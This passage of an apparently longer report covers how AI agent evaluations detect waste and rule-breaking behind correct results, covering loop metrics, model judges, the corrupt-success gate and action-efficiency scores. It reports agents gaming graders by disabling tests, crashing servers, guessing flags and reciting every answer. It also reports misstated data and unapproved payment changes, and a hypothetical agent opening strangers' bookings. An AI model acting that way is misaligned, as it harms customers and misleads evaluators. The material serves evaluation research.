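With a sound verifier, these problems mostly go away and cost becomes the main limit. For example, a benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI requires an AI system to prove or disprove each of 68 conjectures in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of the many hundreds of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, selected conjectures from it that he considered interesting and difficult. All 68 were open in August 2026.

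The checker is hard to fool. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists the tricks it blocks, such as redefining a term to make the conjecture trivial or assuming the result as an axiom. People still have to trust the core of Lean, the checker and its sandbox. They also have to trust that the Lean version of a conjecture means what Erdős meant. In an earlier project by other researchers, an agent disproved an Erdős conjecture under one reading of the word "density" and proved it under another, while a third reading remained open. Both results were valid, but no proof checker could determine which reading Erdős had in mind.

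Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each given one attempt per conjecture with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with GPT-6 Astra on larger budgets. Across all attempts, the model solved five conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000.

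| | Solved | Total cost | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt each at $300 | 2 | about $20,000 | about $10,000 |
| All attempts | 5 | over $220,000 | over $44,000 |

The solutions look far cheaper if one counts only the successful attempts, which cost about $4,600 in total. Roughly 98% of the money went on attempts that produced nothing. Adamczewski and Bloom complain that announcements of AI results in mathematics usually leave out the failures, which gives readers "a numerator without a denominator". Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), shows that the number of conjectures solved by anyone had risen to 17 by 29 October 2026, but this count also leaves out failed attempts.

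GPT-6 Astra disproved a third conjecture during the scored run, one that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the program that tracked spending used a cheaper model's prices. At the real prices, the disproof cost $405, which was too much for Adamczewski and Bloom to count it. Excluding it makes sense for a score, but the disproof would be no more valid if it had cost less. The cost doesn't matter to a mathematician who wants to know whether the conjecture is true, but it does matter to someone who wants to know how good the model is at mathematics.

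### Puzzles that were meant to resist search

The same distinction explains why brute force was a problem for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet designed the puzzles to measure how efficiently a system learns something new.

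A program can attack such a puzzle without learning much. It can try combinations of simple operations, such as rotating the grid or recolouring a shape, and keep any that reproduce all the examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the puzzles need only one or two steps of reasoning, and that they proved vulnerable to brute-force search given enough computing power. With 100 possible operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs to try but 10 billion five-step ones. The second version, ARC-AGI-2, therefore uses puzzles with more steps that depend on one another, and more answers that look plausible but are wrong.

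Search found correct answers on ARC-AGI-1, but nobody needed the solved grids themselves. The score was useful only as evidence of efficient learning, and search weakened that evidence. In chess, by contrast, the programmers wanted to win, so brute-force search was an acceptable way to succeed.

Cost figures help interpret such scores. OpenAI's o3 cost about $4,500 per puzzle on ARC-AGI-1, and a year later GPT-5.2 cost about $12. Vahdati and colleagues attribute much of this drop to running fewer tries in parallel. They ask whether success through massive search is intelligence or an imitation of it, which is hard to settle without an agreed definition of intelligence. It is easier to report the cost next to the score. ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, also takes into account how many actions an agent uses.

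### When every guess is an act

So far, a failed try has used only computing power. A program that fails its tests gets deleted, and a failed proof stays in the sandbox. On a live system, the agent has to act to find out whether the action was right. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.02$, an agent makes about 32 rejected tries on average before the first acceptance. If each try is an email to a customer or a charge to a card, that is 32 unwanted emails or charges, which even a perfect verifier couldn't undo.

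Failed actions can be hard to undo. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that searches through possible actions on websites and sometimes needs to return to an earlier page. Earlier systems reset the whole environment and replayed every action up to that point, which is possible on a test site but not on a real airline's site. WebOperator first tries the return in a second browser tab and checks the result against a saved snapshot, so a failed attempt doesn't disturb the main tab. This works for temporary changes, such as a half-completed form, but it can't unsend a message.

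Brute-force search can be harmless even when a task involves a live system, as long as the wrong guesses don't change that system. If a customer wants the cheapest route with two stops, the agent can compare thousands of combinations of published flights and book only the cheapest. It can also work out a complicated database change by trial and error on a copy, then make the real change once.

Run C fails on almost every count. The airline's system accepts any reference that exists. If the airline has 50,000 open bookings and the agent guesses at random, a reference that opens has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being this customer's, so $q$ is 49,999 times $p$. The run ended well through extraordinary luck, and the agent would most likely have changed a stranger's booking. Checking that the name matched wouldn't make the method acceptable, because the agent would still have to open other people's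 bookings, and it could have asked the customer for the reference instead.

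## How do evaluators detect a bad path behind a correct result?

A patient reader could find most of the faults in runs B to E by reading the trajectories. But an evaluation can produce thousands of trajectories, and few evaluators have time to read them all. A short program can catch some kinds of waste at almost no cost. A language model costs more but can look for subtler faults. Human readers are usually the most expensive and the hardest to replace.

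### Matching repeated calls

The easiest check is to search the log for calls the agent made more than once. The exact-repeat rule in *DeLoop* is slightly stricter because it counts a repeat only if the call also returned the same observation. In the booking runs, this rule catches the repetition in B and E but misses the faults in C and D.

### Finding loops in the states an agent visits

*TIDE* (2026), a method for diagnosing agents from recorded runs, treats a run as a path through states, in which action $a_i$ leads from state $s_i$ to state $s_{i+1}$. A cycle is a stretch of the path that ends in the state where it began and visits no other state twice:

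$$l_{ij}=[s_i,a_i,\ldots,a_{j-1},s_j],\qquad s_i=s_j,\qquad s_p\neq s_q\ \text{ for all } i\le p<q<j$$

An action that changes nothing is a cycle of length one. A single cycle isn't a fault, because an agent that reaches a dead end has to turn back. A loop is a cycle that repeats the one immediately before it, with the same states and the same actions. If $\mathcal L_{\text{loop}}$ is the set of loops, the loop ratio is

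$$LR=\frac{\sum_{l_{ij}\in\mathcal L_{\text{loop}}}(j-i)}{\text{total actions}}$$

Suppose an agent changes the date of a booking through the airline's website in twelve steps, starting from the home page:

| Step | Action | Page afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the booking | Booking |
| 2 | Open the fare rules | Fare rules |
| 3 | Go back | Booking |
| 4 | Open the fare rules | Fare rules |
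| 5 | Go back | Booking |
| 6 | Press "Change date" | Booking |
| 7 | Press "Change date" | Booking |
| 8 | Press "Change date" | Booking |
| 9 | Select the passenger | Booking, passenger selected |
| 10 | Press "Change date" | Calendar |
| 11 | Choose the new date | Review |
| 12 | Confirm | Confirmation |

Steps 2 and 3 form a cycle, and steps 4 and 5 repeat it, which adds 2 to the sum. Step 6 is a new cycle because the button doesn't work until the agent selects a passenger. Steps 7 and 8 repeat it and add 1 each. The loop ratio is therefore $(2+1+1)/12$, or 33%. The exact-repeat rule flags the same four steps.

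The formula can count some actions twice in longer loops. If the agent had opened the fare rules a third time and gone back again, there would be overlapping loops starting from the fare rules page and the booking page. The published pseudocode undercounts because it compares each cycle only with the last one it found, which in a back-and-forth is the overlapping cycle from the other page. Followed literally, it misses steps 4 and 5 and gives a ratio of 17%. Evaluators should therefore check how a program counts actions before comparing its ratios with someone else's.

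The reported ratios vary widely. In FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid without falling into holes, loops made up 63.3% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's actions and none of DeepSeek-R1's. *TIDE* reports that larger models in the same family loop less, but this doesn't hold in every environment. In a simulated web shop, the ratio was 36.7% for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 5.7% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, while in FrozenLake it was 32.0% for the smaller model and 37.7% for the larger one.

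The method also includes a measure of how quickly an agent solves its tasks. If $P_t$ is the share of tasks that the agent has solved within $t$ steps, and the evaluator looks at the first $T$ steps, the "area under variation" is

$$AUV=\frac{1}{T}\left(P_1+P_2+\cdots+P_{T-1}+\tfrac{1}{2}P_T\right)$$

DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both solved 80.7% of a set of simulated household tasks, but DeepSeek scored 0.590 on this measure and Gemini scored 0.629 because Gemini tended to finish sooner. The difference shows that DeepSeek was slower, but it doesn't identify any particular step as wasted.

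Evaluators can compute both measures from existing logs without running the agent again. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, the agent UI-TARS-72B-DPO had an area of 26.3% on runs without loops and 5.3% on runs with them. Hard tasks could explain part of this gap. For agents that work from a screen, the program compares screenshots and treats two as the same state if their similarity is at least 0.999. This test could miss a loop if a clock on the screen changes, and it could treat two different states as the same if the difference is small but important, such as a ticked box.

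### False alarms and misses

A program that looks for repeats can't tell whether the agent had a good reason for repeating itself. Here is how three simple rules treat six kinds of behaviour, if the state in the loop ratio is the condition of the environment:

| What the agent does | Same call | Same call and reply | Loop ratio | Is it waste? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up one booking forty times | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it | Yes |
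| Asks four times whether a slow refund has finished | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it | Usually not |
| Gets "server busy" twice, then succeeds | Flags it | Flags it | Flags it | No |
| Rereads a file after changing it | Flags it | Misses it | Misses it | No |
| Alternates between two useless lookups | Flags it | Flags it | Misses it | Yes |
| Searches for one fact in five wordings | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Yes |

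The refund is a hard case because the replies are identical until it finishes, so the log shows a loop even though the agent is right to wait. An evaluator could exempt calls that check the status of a job, but that would also exempt an agent that checks every second on a refund that takes a day. A limit on retries has a similar weakness, because the right limit depends on how long the server stays busy.

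If a rule counts repeated actions as looping without comparing the replies, it wrongly flags an agent for rereading a file it has edited. Comparing the replies fixes this, since the file's contents have changed. But an agent may also reread a file because another program might have changed it. If the file hasn't changed, the reply is the same as before, so this sensible check still counts as looping.

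The loop ratio misses the alternating lookups because it doesn't count a cycle that contains a smaller cycle. Neither lookup changes the database, so each one is a cycle of length one, and the pair therefore doesn't count as a cycle. The agent never makes the same lookup twice in a row, so the ratio stays at zero however long the agent alternates between them. If the program instead treats the latest reply as the state, the formula finds the loop.

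Paraphrased searches get past all three rules. An agent might search for "Gold baggage allowance", then "free bags for Gold members", then "how many bags can Gold customers check". If all three return the same policy page, the second and third add nothing. A program could catch this by comparing the results instead of the queries, but it could miss different pages that contain the same facts. Chen and colleagues found near-duplicate calls more often in some successful runs than in failed ones, so matching queries more loosely brings back false alarms.

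### Could the agent have left a call out?

A more direct test of waste is to delete a call from the trajectory, replay the rest on a fresh copy of the database and compare the end states. Deleting any one of the forty lookups in run B leaves the end state unchanged. This doesn't show that all forty are unnecessary, so the evaluator has to keep deleting calls one at a time.

However, the replay would also pass without the last lookup, because a lookup never changes the database and the later calls in the replay already contain the information the agent got from it. It would pass without the identity check in run A for the same reason. The evaluator therefore also has to check what the agent learned from a call and whether the policy required the call, and comparing databases can't show either.

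A stricter version removes the call and lets the agent itself continue from there. This shows whether the agent needed the information, but it takes a lot of compute. Agents behave differently from run to run, so each call has to be tested several times. Testing fifty calls five times each would take 250 partial runs.

Hindsight also makes reasonable searching look wasteful. Suppose an agent reads four files before it finds a bug in the fifth. The first four reads seem unnecessary once the evaluator knows where the bug is, but the agent couldn't have known that when it read them. The failed guesses in run C are just as easy to delete, but they were a poor choice because the agent could have asked the customer for the booking reference. A deletion test can't reveal this because it covers only the calls the agent made.

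Some benchmarks list the actions that each task requires, which allows a rougher check. Cao and colleagues used such lists to validate a model judge. They compared the set of actions that the agent performed with the set that the task expected:

$$\mathcal A^{\text{excess}}=\mathcal A^{\text{performed}}\setminus\mathcal A^{\text{expected}}$$

The excess set contained at least one action in 60 of the 67 cases where the judge reported an unnecessary call. This is fairly weak support, because the extra action may not be the call the judge flagged. Comparing sets also ignores repeats, so run B would have no excess actions.

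### Asking a model to find repetition

A language model can take the context into account, at least in principle. Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck*, had the model Kimi-K2 list the repetitive steps in runs from a simulated household and a simulated science lab. Their prompt sets four conditions for a repetitive step:

- It is identical or functionally equivalent to an earlier action.
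- It comes after negative feedback from the environment.
- It yields no new information and changes nothing.
- It doesn't help with the task.

The judge's prompt also excludes repetitions that belong to a necessary sequence. In its worked example, the agent opens a cabinet, finds it empty, and opens it twice more, and those two extra steps count as repetitive. Later the agent finds a key and opens the cabinet with it, which doesn't count because the situation has changed. It then fails to fit a microwave into a fridge, and its next two attempts count as repetitive.

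The words "functionally equivalent" should let a judge catch paraphrased searches that a string comparison would miss. But the judge might not flag run B, because all forty lookups succeeded and the agent never received negative feedback. The prompt's examples are inconsistent about whether negative feedback is required. One of them is checking an inventory several times when it contains nothing new, which doesn't obviously involve any.

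Another example is retrying an action immediately after it fails. Flagging this makes sense in the household simulation, where the same action in the same situation always gives the same result. On a live service, the judge would probably also flag an agent that sensibly retries after a brief fault. A prompt that works well in a simulation may therefore need rewriting before anyone uses it on an airline's logs.

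Cao and colleagues give their judge a broader definition of waste that covers redundant calls, irrelevant calls and queries after the task is complete. The judge should flag run B even without negative feedback, and run E because its checks come after the date change.

Catching a bad step before the agent takes it would be more useful. *Efficient Agents* (2025) tried something like this on GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, GPT-4o scored them, and the agent took the highest-scoring one. Going from one proposal to four raised accuracy from 53.3% to 53.9% and token use by about a third. GPT-4o may have been poor at judging single steps, or the proposals may have been too similar for the choice to matter.

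### Procedure-Aware Evaluation

A judge can also look for broken rules and false statements. The test of corrupt success by Cao and colleagues is part of a larger framework that they call Procedure-Aware Evaluation, which has four axes:

- Utility is the benchmark's own verdict on whether the agent completed the task.
- Efficiency covers turns, time, tokens and tool calls, along with the judge's rating of waste.
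- Interaction quality covers how much the customer has to write, how long the agent's messages are, and whether the agent is polite, respects the customer's wishes and answers every question.
- Procedural integrity covers whether the agent followed the rules and told the truth.

On the last axis, the judge makes four comparisons. It checks the agent's actions against the rules (policy compliance), the agent's statements about the rules against the rules themselves (policy faithfulness), the agent's claims about what it has done against the calls in the log (execution consistency), and the facts the agent reports against what the tools returned (data faithfulness).

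The gate multiplies the benchmark's verdict $U$ by these four results and two from interaction quality:

$$U'=U\cdot I_{pc}\cdot I_{pf}\cdot I_{ec}\cdot I_{df}\cdot I_{\text{intent}}\cdot I_{qf}$$

Every factor is 0 or 1, so a single violation turns a success into a failure. In run D, the database is correct and $U=1$, but the missing identity check makes $I_{pc}=0$, so $U'=0$. The last two factors record whether the agent respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

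Applied to τ-bench, with GPT-5 as the judge, the gate had a large effect:

| Tasks and model | Success rate | Success rate after the gate | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
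| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

On the retail tasks, Mistral scores higher than Kimi before the gate is applied and lower afterwards. A shop that chose between them by their success rates before the gate would pick the agent that broke the rules more often.

The models also fail in different ways. In the airline runs, 78% of Kimi's violations involved breaking or misstating the policy, while more than half of Mistral's involved false statements about data or policy. A program that compares each price in a message with the price in the database might help Mistral much more than Kimi.

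Some of these runs would have caused trouble for a customer. In one, Kimi moved a passenger to the right flight and the database was correct, but it told the passenger that one leg departed at 5:00 pm when the tool had returned 23:00. It also switched the payment method from a certificate to a gift card without asking. A search for repeated calls would have missed both faults.

In another case, a customer with a regular membership claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation. The benchmark required GPT-5 only to look up the customer's profile and leave the database unchanged. GPT-5 did both, and the profile listed a regular membership, but it then transferred the customer to a human agent with a note describing her as a Gold member. The run earned full marks, although the human agent might well have paid her compensation she wasn't entitled to.

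### How far can evaluators trust the judge?

Cao and colleagues checked a random sample of 150 of the judge's assessments by hand and confirmed 134 (89.3%). They also read all 131 airline runs that the benchmark had passed and the judge had failed, and agreed with the judge in 93.8% to 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's share of corrupt successes on the airline tasks only from about 27% to 25%.

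The reading of the 131 airline runs covered only runs that the judge had flagged, so it can't show how many violations the judge missed. The true share of corrupt successes could be higher than reported. This matters most for GPT-5, which judged its own runs and had the lowest reported share. If its judging was too lenient, the violations it missed would be in runs that nobody reread. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but using a second judge from another company or checking some unflagged runs by hand would help settle the question.

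The choice of judge can matter a great deal, as *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) found when it compared three models as judges of whether an AI system's written reasoning matches its answer. It then used one judge for every system so that all the results were on the same scale. Cao and colleagues also used a single judge, but a common scale doesn't remove any bias the judge has towards one of the systems.

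The gate also compounds the judge's small errors. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 2% of clean results on each of the six tests, and the errors are independent. A faultless run then passes all six with probability $0.98^6$, or about 89%, so about one in nine faultless successes looks corrupt. The hand check suggests the real problem on the airline tasks was smaller than this.

A more basic limit is that all violations count equally. One Mistral run failed for charging a customer $209 after the customer had agreed to $69, but an unnecessary transfer to a human agent also fails a run. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk, which seems sensible, though someone would have to choose the weights. The two policy tests also need a written policy, so they can't detect breaches of unwritten norms that every experienced employee knows.

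Sometimes the flaw is in the benchmark. In one run, a customer wanted to cancel a ticket that the airline's rules didn't allow her to cancel. GPT-5 refused, then found her a new flight for $186. She accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never booked the flight and the run passed. If it had booked the flight, the database check would have failed the run, even though the task's written requirements only forbade cancelling or changing the old ticket.

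The judge flagged this run because the agent promised a booking that never happened, which wasn't the agent's fault. It also flagged the agent, fairly, for trying to transfer the customer after she had refused. A reader can tell these two complaints apart by reading the transcript, but not from the final score of 0.

### Agents that pass by doing nothing

The do-nothing agent that scores 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks is easy to detect from its trajectory, because it makes no tool calls. Evaluators can also find the problem before they test any real agent by running a do-nothing agent as a control. If the control scores 38%, a real agent's score of 40% is little evidence of skill.

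Evaluators have a harder time telling a lazy pass from a correct refusal, because both leave the database unchanged. Before refusing a refund, a careful agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable and explains this to the customer. A lazy agent might refuse every refund without looking anything up, and be right whenever the task forbids one. An evaluator could exclude this lazy agent by requiring at least one relevant lookup before a refusal. But an agent could still make the lookup, ignore the result and refuse, so the evaluator should also include similar tasks in which the refund is allowed.

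An agent can also pass a weak check by systematically listing every possible answer, if the grader only looks for a certain string. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends searching transcripts for this behavior. In the τ-bench task with the water bottle, for example, the grader looks for two particular amounts in the agent's messages. An agent that recited the refund for every possible combination of items would include both amounts, whether or not it knew which ones mattered. The transcript shows whether an agent tried this and whether the grader accepted it.

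### Searching old transcripts for cheating

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, has used model judges to search its past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe one case from CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a known security flaw. The grader checks only whether the attack had the required effect, such as making the server stop responding. Some agents flooded the server until it crashed. GPT-4o, for instance, sent it an endless stream of random data. This produced the end state the grader checks for, but it didn't show that the agent could exploit the flaw.

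CAISI found successful cheating in these shares of its logs:

| Benchmark | What the agent did | Share of logs, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Read a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the flaw | 4.8% |

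CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes a procedure in which three models review each transcript. The models receive a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, examples of what to include and exclude, and an "other" category for anything new. They also receive the original score and information about the intended solution, which NIST found made the reviews more reliable. Each model gives a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. CAISI kept detections with an average confidence of at least 5, so scores of 8, 6 and 1 would count, but 9, 4 and 1 would not, even if the first model had found a real case.

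People then confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. This removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases, so the shares in the table are lower bounds. The shares also come from ordinary benchmarks, not from tasks that researchers built to provoke cheating.

Attempts were much more common than successes. On Cybench, an agent proves that it has solved a puzzle by submitting a secret string. All fourteen models in this part of the review tried to guess the string on at least one of the forty puzzles, and some did so in most of their attempts at the puzzles. This is brute-force search like run C's, and it never succeeded, only because the strings were too hard to guess. An evaluator who saw only the scores would not know that the models had tried.

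A judge's flags are less reliable when bad runs are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. If 0.3% of 10,000 runs are bad, it catches 27 of the 30 bad runs and raises about 100 false alarms, so only about one flag in five is correct. If 27% of the runs are bad, as with GPT-5 on τ-bench, about 97% of the same judge's flags are correct. The precision of around 95% that Cao and colleagues found therefore doesn't mean that a similar judge could search for rare cheating without human help.

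### What people still have to read

Human review is the slowest method, but people can notice faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Cao and colleagues found the flaws in the benchmark itself by reading all 131 flagged airline runs. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* encourages evaluators to also look for quality problems such as refusals and faulty tools, since a score can be misleading for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability.

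Newer tools aim to reduce how much reviewers have to read. *Transect* (2026) turns a long transcript into an outline of what the agent did, with links to the original turns. In one example, it marks where the agent compressed its history and labels each stretch of research. A reviewer can go straight to the part that looks odd and check the label against the source. The reviewer still relies partly on the labels, though, and might miss an unauthorised purchase in the middle of a stretch labelled "research".

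*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) gives advice on building a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for one kind of behaviour. It recommends including worked examples in the scanner's prompt and having the scanner cite the messages that support each verdict, so that a person can check it quickly. Its sample commands try the scanner on ten or twenty transcripts. The paper also recommends letting a scanner stop at the first instance it finds, which saves money. That is fine for run D, where one unauthorised change is enough for a verdict. For run B, a scanner that stopped early would show that the agent repeated a lookup, but not whether it did so twice or forty times.

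## How can a benchmark score penalise waste?

Outcome grading gives runs A and B the same mark, although run A takes four calls and run B takes 43. A benchmark can score them differently by comparing each run with a reference, such as the shortest route or the number of actions a person needed, and deducting marks for the excess. The result depends heavily on what the benchmark counts, whose performance it uses as the reference, and how it combines efficiency with success.

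### Success weighted by path length

Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, proposed such a score for robots that find their way through buildings. Success weighted by path length (SPL) first gives each test run a score:

$$\text{run score}=s\times\frac{d}{\max(d,\,p)}$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the robot reaches its goal and 0 if it doesn't, $d$ is the length of the shortest path, and $p$ is the length of the path the robot took. SPL is the average score over all runs. If the kitchen is 10 metres away and the robot travels 25 metres to reach it, the run scores $10/25=0.4$.

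The robot must also perform a "DONE" action when it arrives. Without it, the run counts as a failure even if the robot is next to the goal, because Anderson and colleagues want to know whether the robot recognised that it had arrived. Run E would fail under this rule because the agent never declares that it has finished.

SPL measures distance, so it doesn't penalise wasted actions that don't change the robot's position. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, point out that a robot can turn a full circle before every move without lowering its score. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that a short path with tight turns can take longer than a slightly longer path that avoids them, so SPL can also favour the slower route.

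Batra and colleagues also warn against comparing SPL between sets of tasks with different path lengths. A two-metre detour lowers the score to 0.67 on a four-metre route, but only to 0.90 on an eighteen-metre one.

SPL also needs a known shortest path. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a Minecraft benchmark, computes one from a simplified model of how players move, so its reference path is only approximate. Even an exact shortest path is a harsh standard in an unfamiliar building, because the robot has to explore to find the way.

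### How ARC-AGI-3 counts actions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) accounts for exploration by comparing agents with people who are also new to the task. Its games are small, turn-based and played on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells players the rules or the goal, so both people and agents have to use some actions to discover them.

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the level score is

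$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

ARC Prize squares the ratio of baseline actions to the agent's actions, so an agent that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. It considered a plain ratio too generous because an agent that needed twice as many actions as a person would score 50%. With run A as the baseline, run B would score about 9% under the plain ratio and less than 1% under the squared one.

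The cap of 1.15 limits how much a shortcut can raise the score. If people need 20 actions for a level and an agent finds an exploit that takes two, that level would dominate the game's score without a cap. ARC Prize's accounts of the cap are inconsistent. The formula above limits the ratio before squaring, which allows a level score of about 1.32, but the paper's text and the online rules give a maximum of 1.15. Under either version, the exploit still earns the highest possible score for the level.

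Later levels count for more because they require the player to combine what it learned earlier. In a game with $n$ levels, level $l$ has weight $l$. If the agent completes the first $k$ levels, its score for the game is

$$E=\min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k}l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}l}\right)$$

With five levels, the weights add up to 15. An agent that completes only the first four can earn at most $10/15$, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays them. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

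ARC Prize also stops an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. Finishing at that point would earn only $(1/5)^2=4\%$ for the level, so ARC Prize says the cutoff makes little difference to the score. But the levels come in order, so an agent that is slow to understand the first one never gets to try the other four, which carry $14/15$ of the weight. If it would have played those efficiently, it loses most of the score it would have earned.

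### Which human sets the standard?

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the baseline for each level was the performance of the second-best first-time player, and an agent could not score more than 100% on any level. ARC Prize changed both rules the following month.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that luck affected the old baseline. In at least one level, a player had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice made it impossible to finish in the minimum number of actions. The 100% cap caused a different problem. A player who easily beat the baseline on every other level could not make up for one weak level, and so would still score below 100%.

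The baseline is now the upper median action count among players who completed the level, which is the third-lowest count when four or five players finish. Suppose four people finish a level in 20, 24, 36 and 50 actions, and an agent takes 48. The old baseline of 24 gives the agent a score of $(24/48)^2=25\%$, and the new baseline of 36 gives it $(36/48)^2=56\%$. Raising the baseline by 50% more than doubles the score because the ratio is squared.

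ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by only about half a percentage point. The best AI models were scoring below 1% at the time, so they had little to gain from an easier baseline. The effect could be much larger for an agent that completes most levels with somewhat more actions than people use.

On levels that only two or three people finished, the new baseline is the same as the old one, because the second-best result is also the upper median. The baseline also excludes everyone who did not finish the level. In one public game, only two of fourteen players completed every level, so the baseline for the hardest level comes from unusually successful players.

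### What the action score leaves out

One objection is that a score based on efficiency can hide how much an agent achieved. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on an early contest with this problem:

| Agent | Levels completed | Actions used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore It Till You Solve It | 12 | 278,158 | 3.64% |
| Fluxonian | 5 | 11,890 | 8.04% |

At that stage, ARC Prize described efficiency as a plain ratio, and squaring it would widen such gaps further. ARC Prize replies that the score is meant to penalise agents that find solutions by trying almost everything. It also promised to distinguish between games completed, levels completed and the score. This meets the objection as long as people read all three figures.

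Another objection is that the score leaves out reasoning and tool calls, because ARC Prize's published rules count only commands that affect the game. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, observes that this strongly favours planning over trial and error. An agent that can write its own simulation of a game can test thousands of moves there and play only the ones that work. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, describes a competition entry that searches through action sequences offline for up to 180 seconds per level and then plays a stored solution, so the score doesn't count its brute-force search.

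ARC Prize replies that action efficiency is meant to measure how much experience an agent needs, and its leaderboard shows the cost of each run on a separate axis. Leaving computation out of the score makes sense when actions are risky. For example, an airline would much rather have an agent consider a thousand bookings in its reasoning than open a thousand real ones. Leaving it out makes less sense when the main concern is the computing bill.

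### GPT-6 Astra and the human baseline

At launch, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with one harness (the program that connects a model to the game) and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

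| Reasoning effort | Standard | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and an average of 51.7% fewer per level. Both figures come from the run that scored 98.6%, not the one that scored 99.9%.

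Before launch, ARC Prize predicted that an AI system might solve a game but would need far more exploration than a person would. It now says this is still true of brute-force methods but not of frontier models, which either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people do. Wasted actions are therefore no longer a reliable sign that the player is a machine, at least in games with fixed rules and a definite goal.

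The harness still affects the score a great deal. At maximum effort, the same model scored 36 points lower when it had to rely on its own notes. Banwait found something similar with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game. The model used 200 to 300 actions and failed when it was given the grid as a table of numbers. It needed 12 to 24 actions with a picture of the grid, and six when it also had a description of the layout and could write scripts. People needed about ten. With only one trial of each version, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a poor efficiency score can reflect how the game was presented as well as the model's ability to plan.

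Astra used about half as many actions as the human baseline but cost roughly eighteen times as much as a person who finished the game. The maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter averaged about $315 per game across the set's 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

### Hard limits and human traces

The simplest way to penalise waste is to fail any run that exceeds a hard limit. But this doesn't penalise waste within the limit, and the result depends on where the limit is set. Run B gets full marks with a limit of 50 calls but fails with a limit of 40. The result also depends on what the limit counts. *MyPCBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a personal computer, allows 100 turns. Some agents perform several actions per turn and can take more than 100 steps, while Claude performs one action per turn and is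 limited to 100.

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, compared agents with people on the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld. Two graduate students worked out the fewest steps a person would need for each task and checked that those steps worked. Abhyankar and colleagues then defined a Weighted Efficiency Score:

$$\text{WES}=\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}r_t\,\frac{\text{human steps}_t}{\text{agent steps}_t}\right)\left(1-\frac{\bar t_{\text{fail}}}{S}\right)$$

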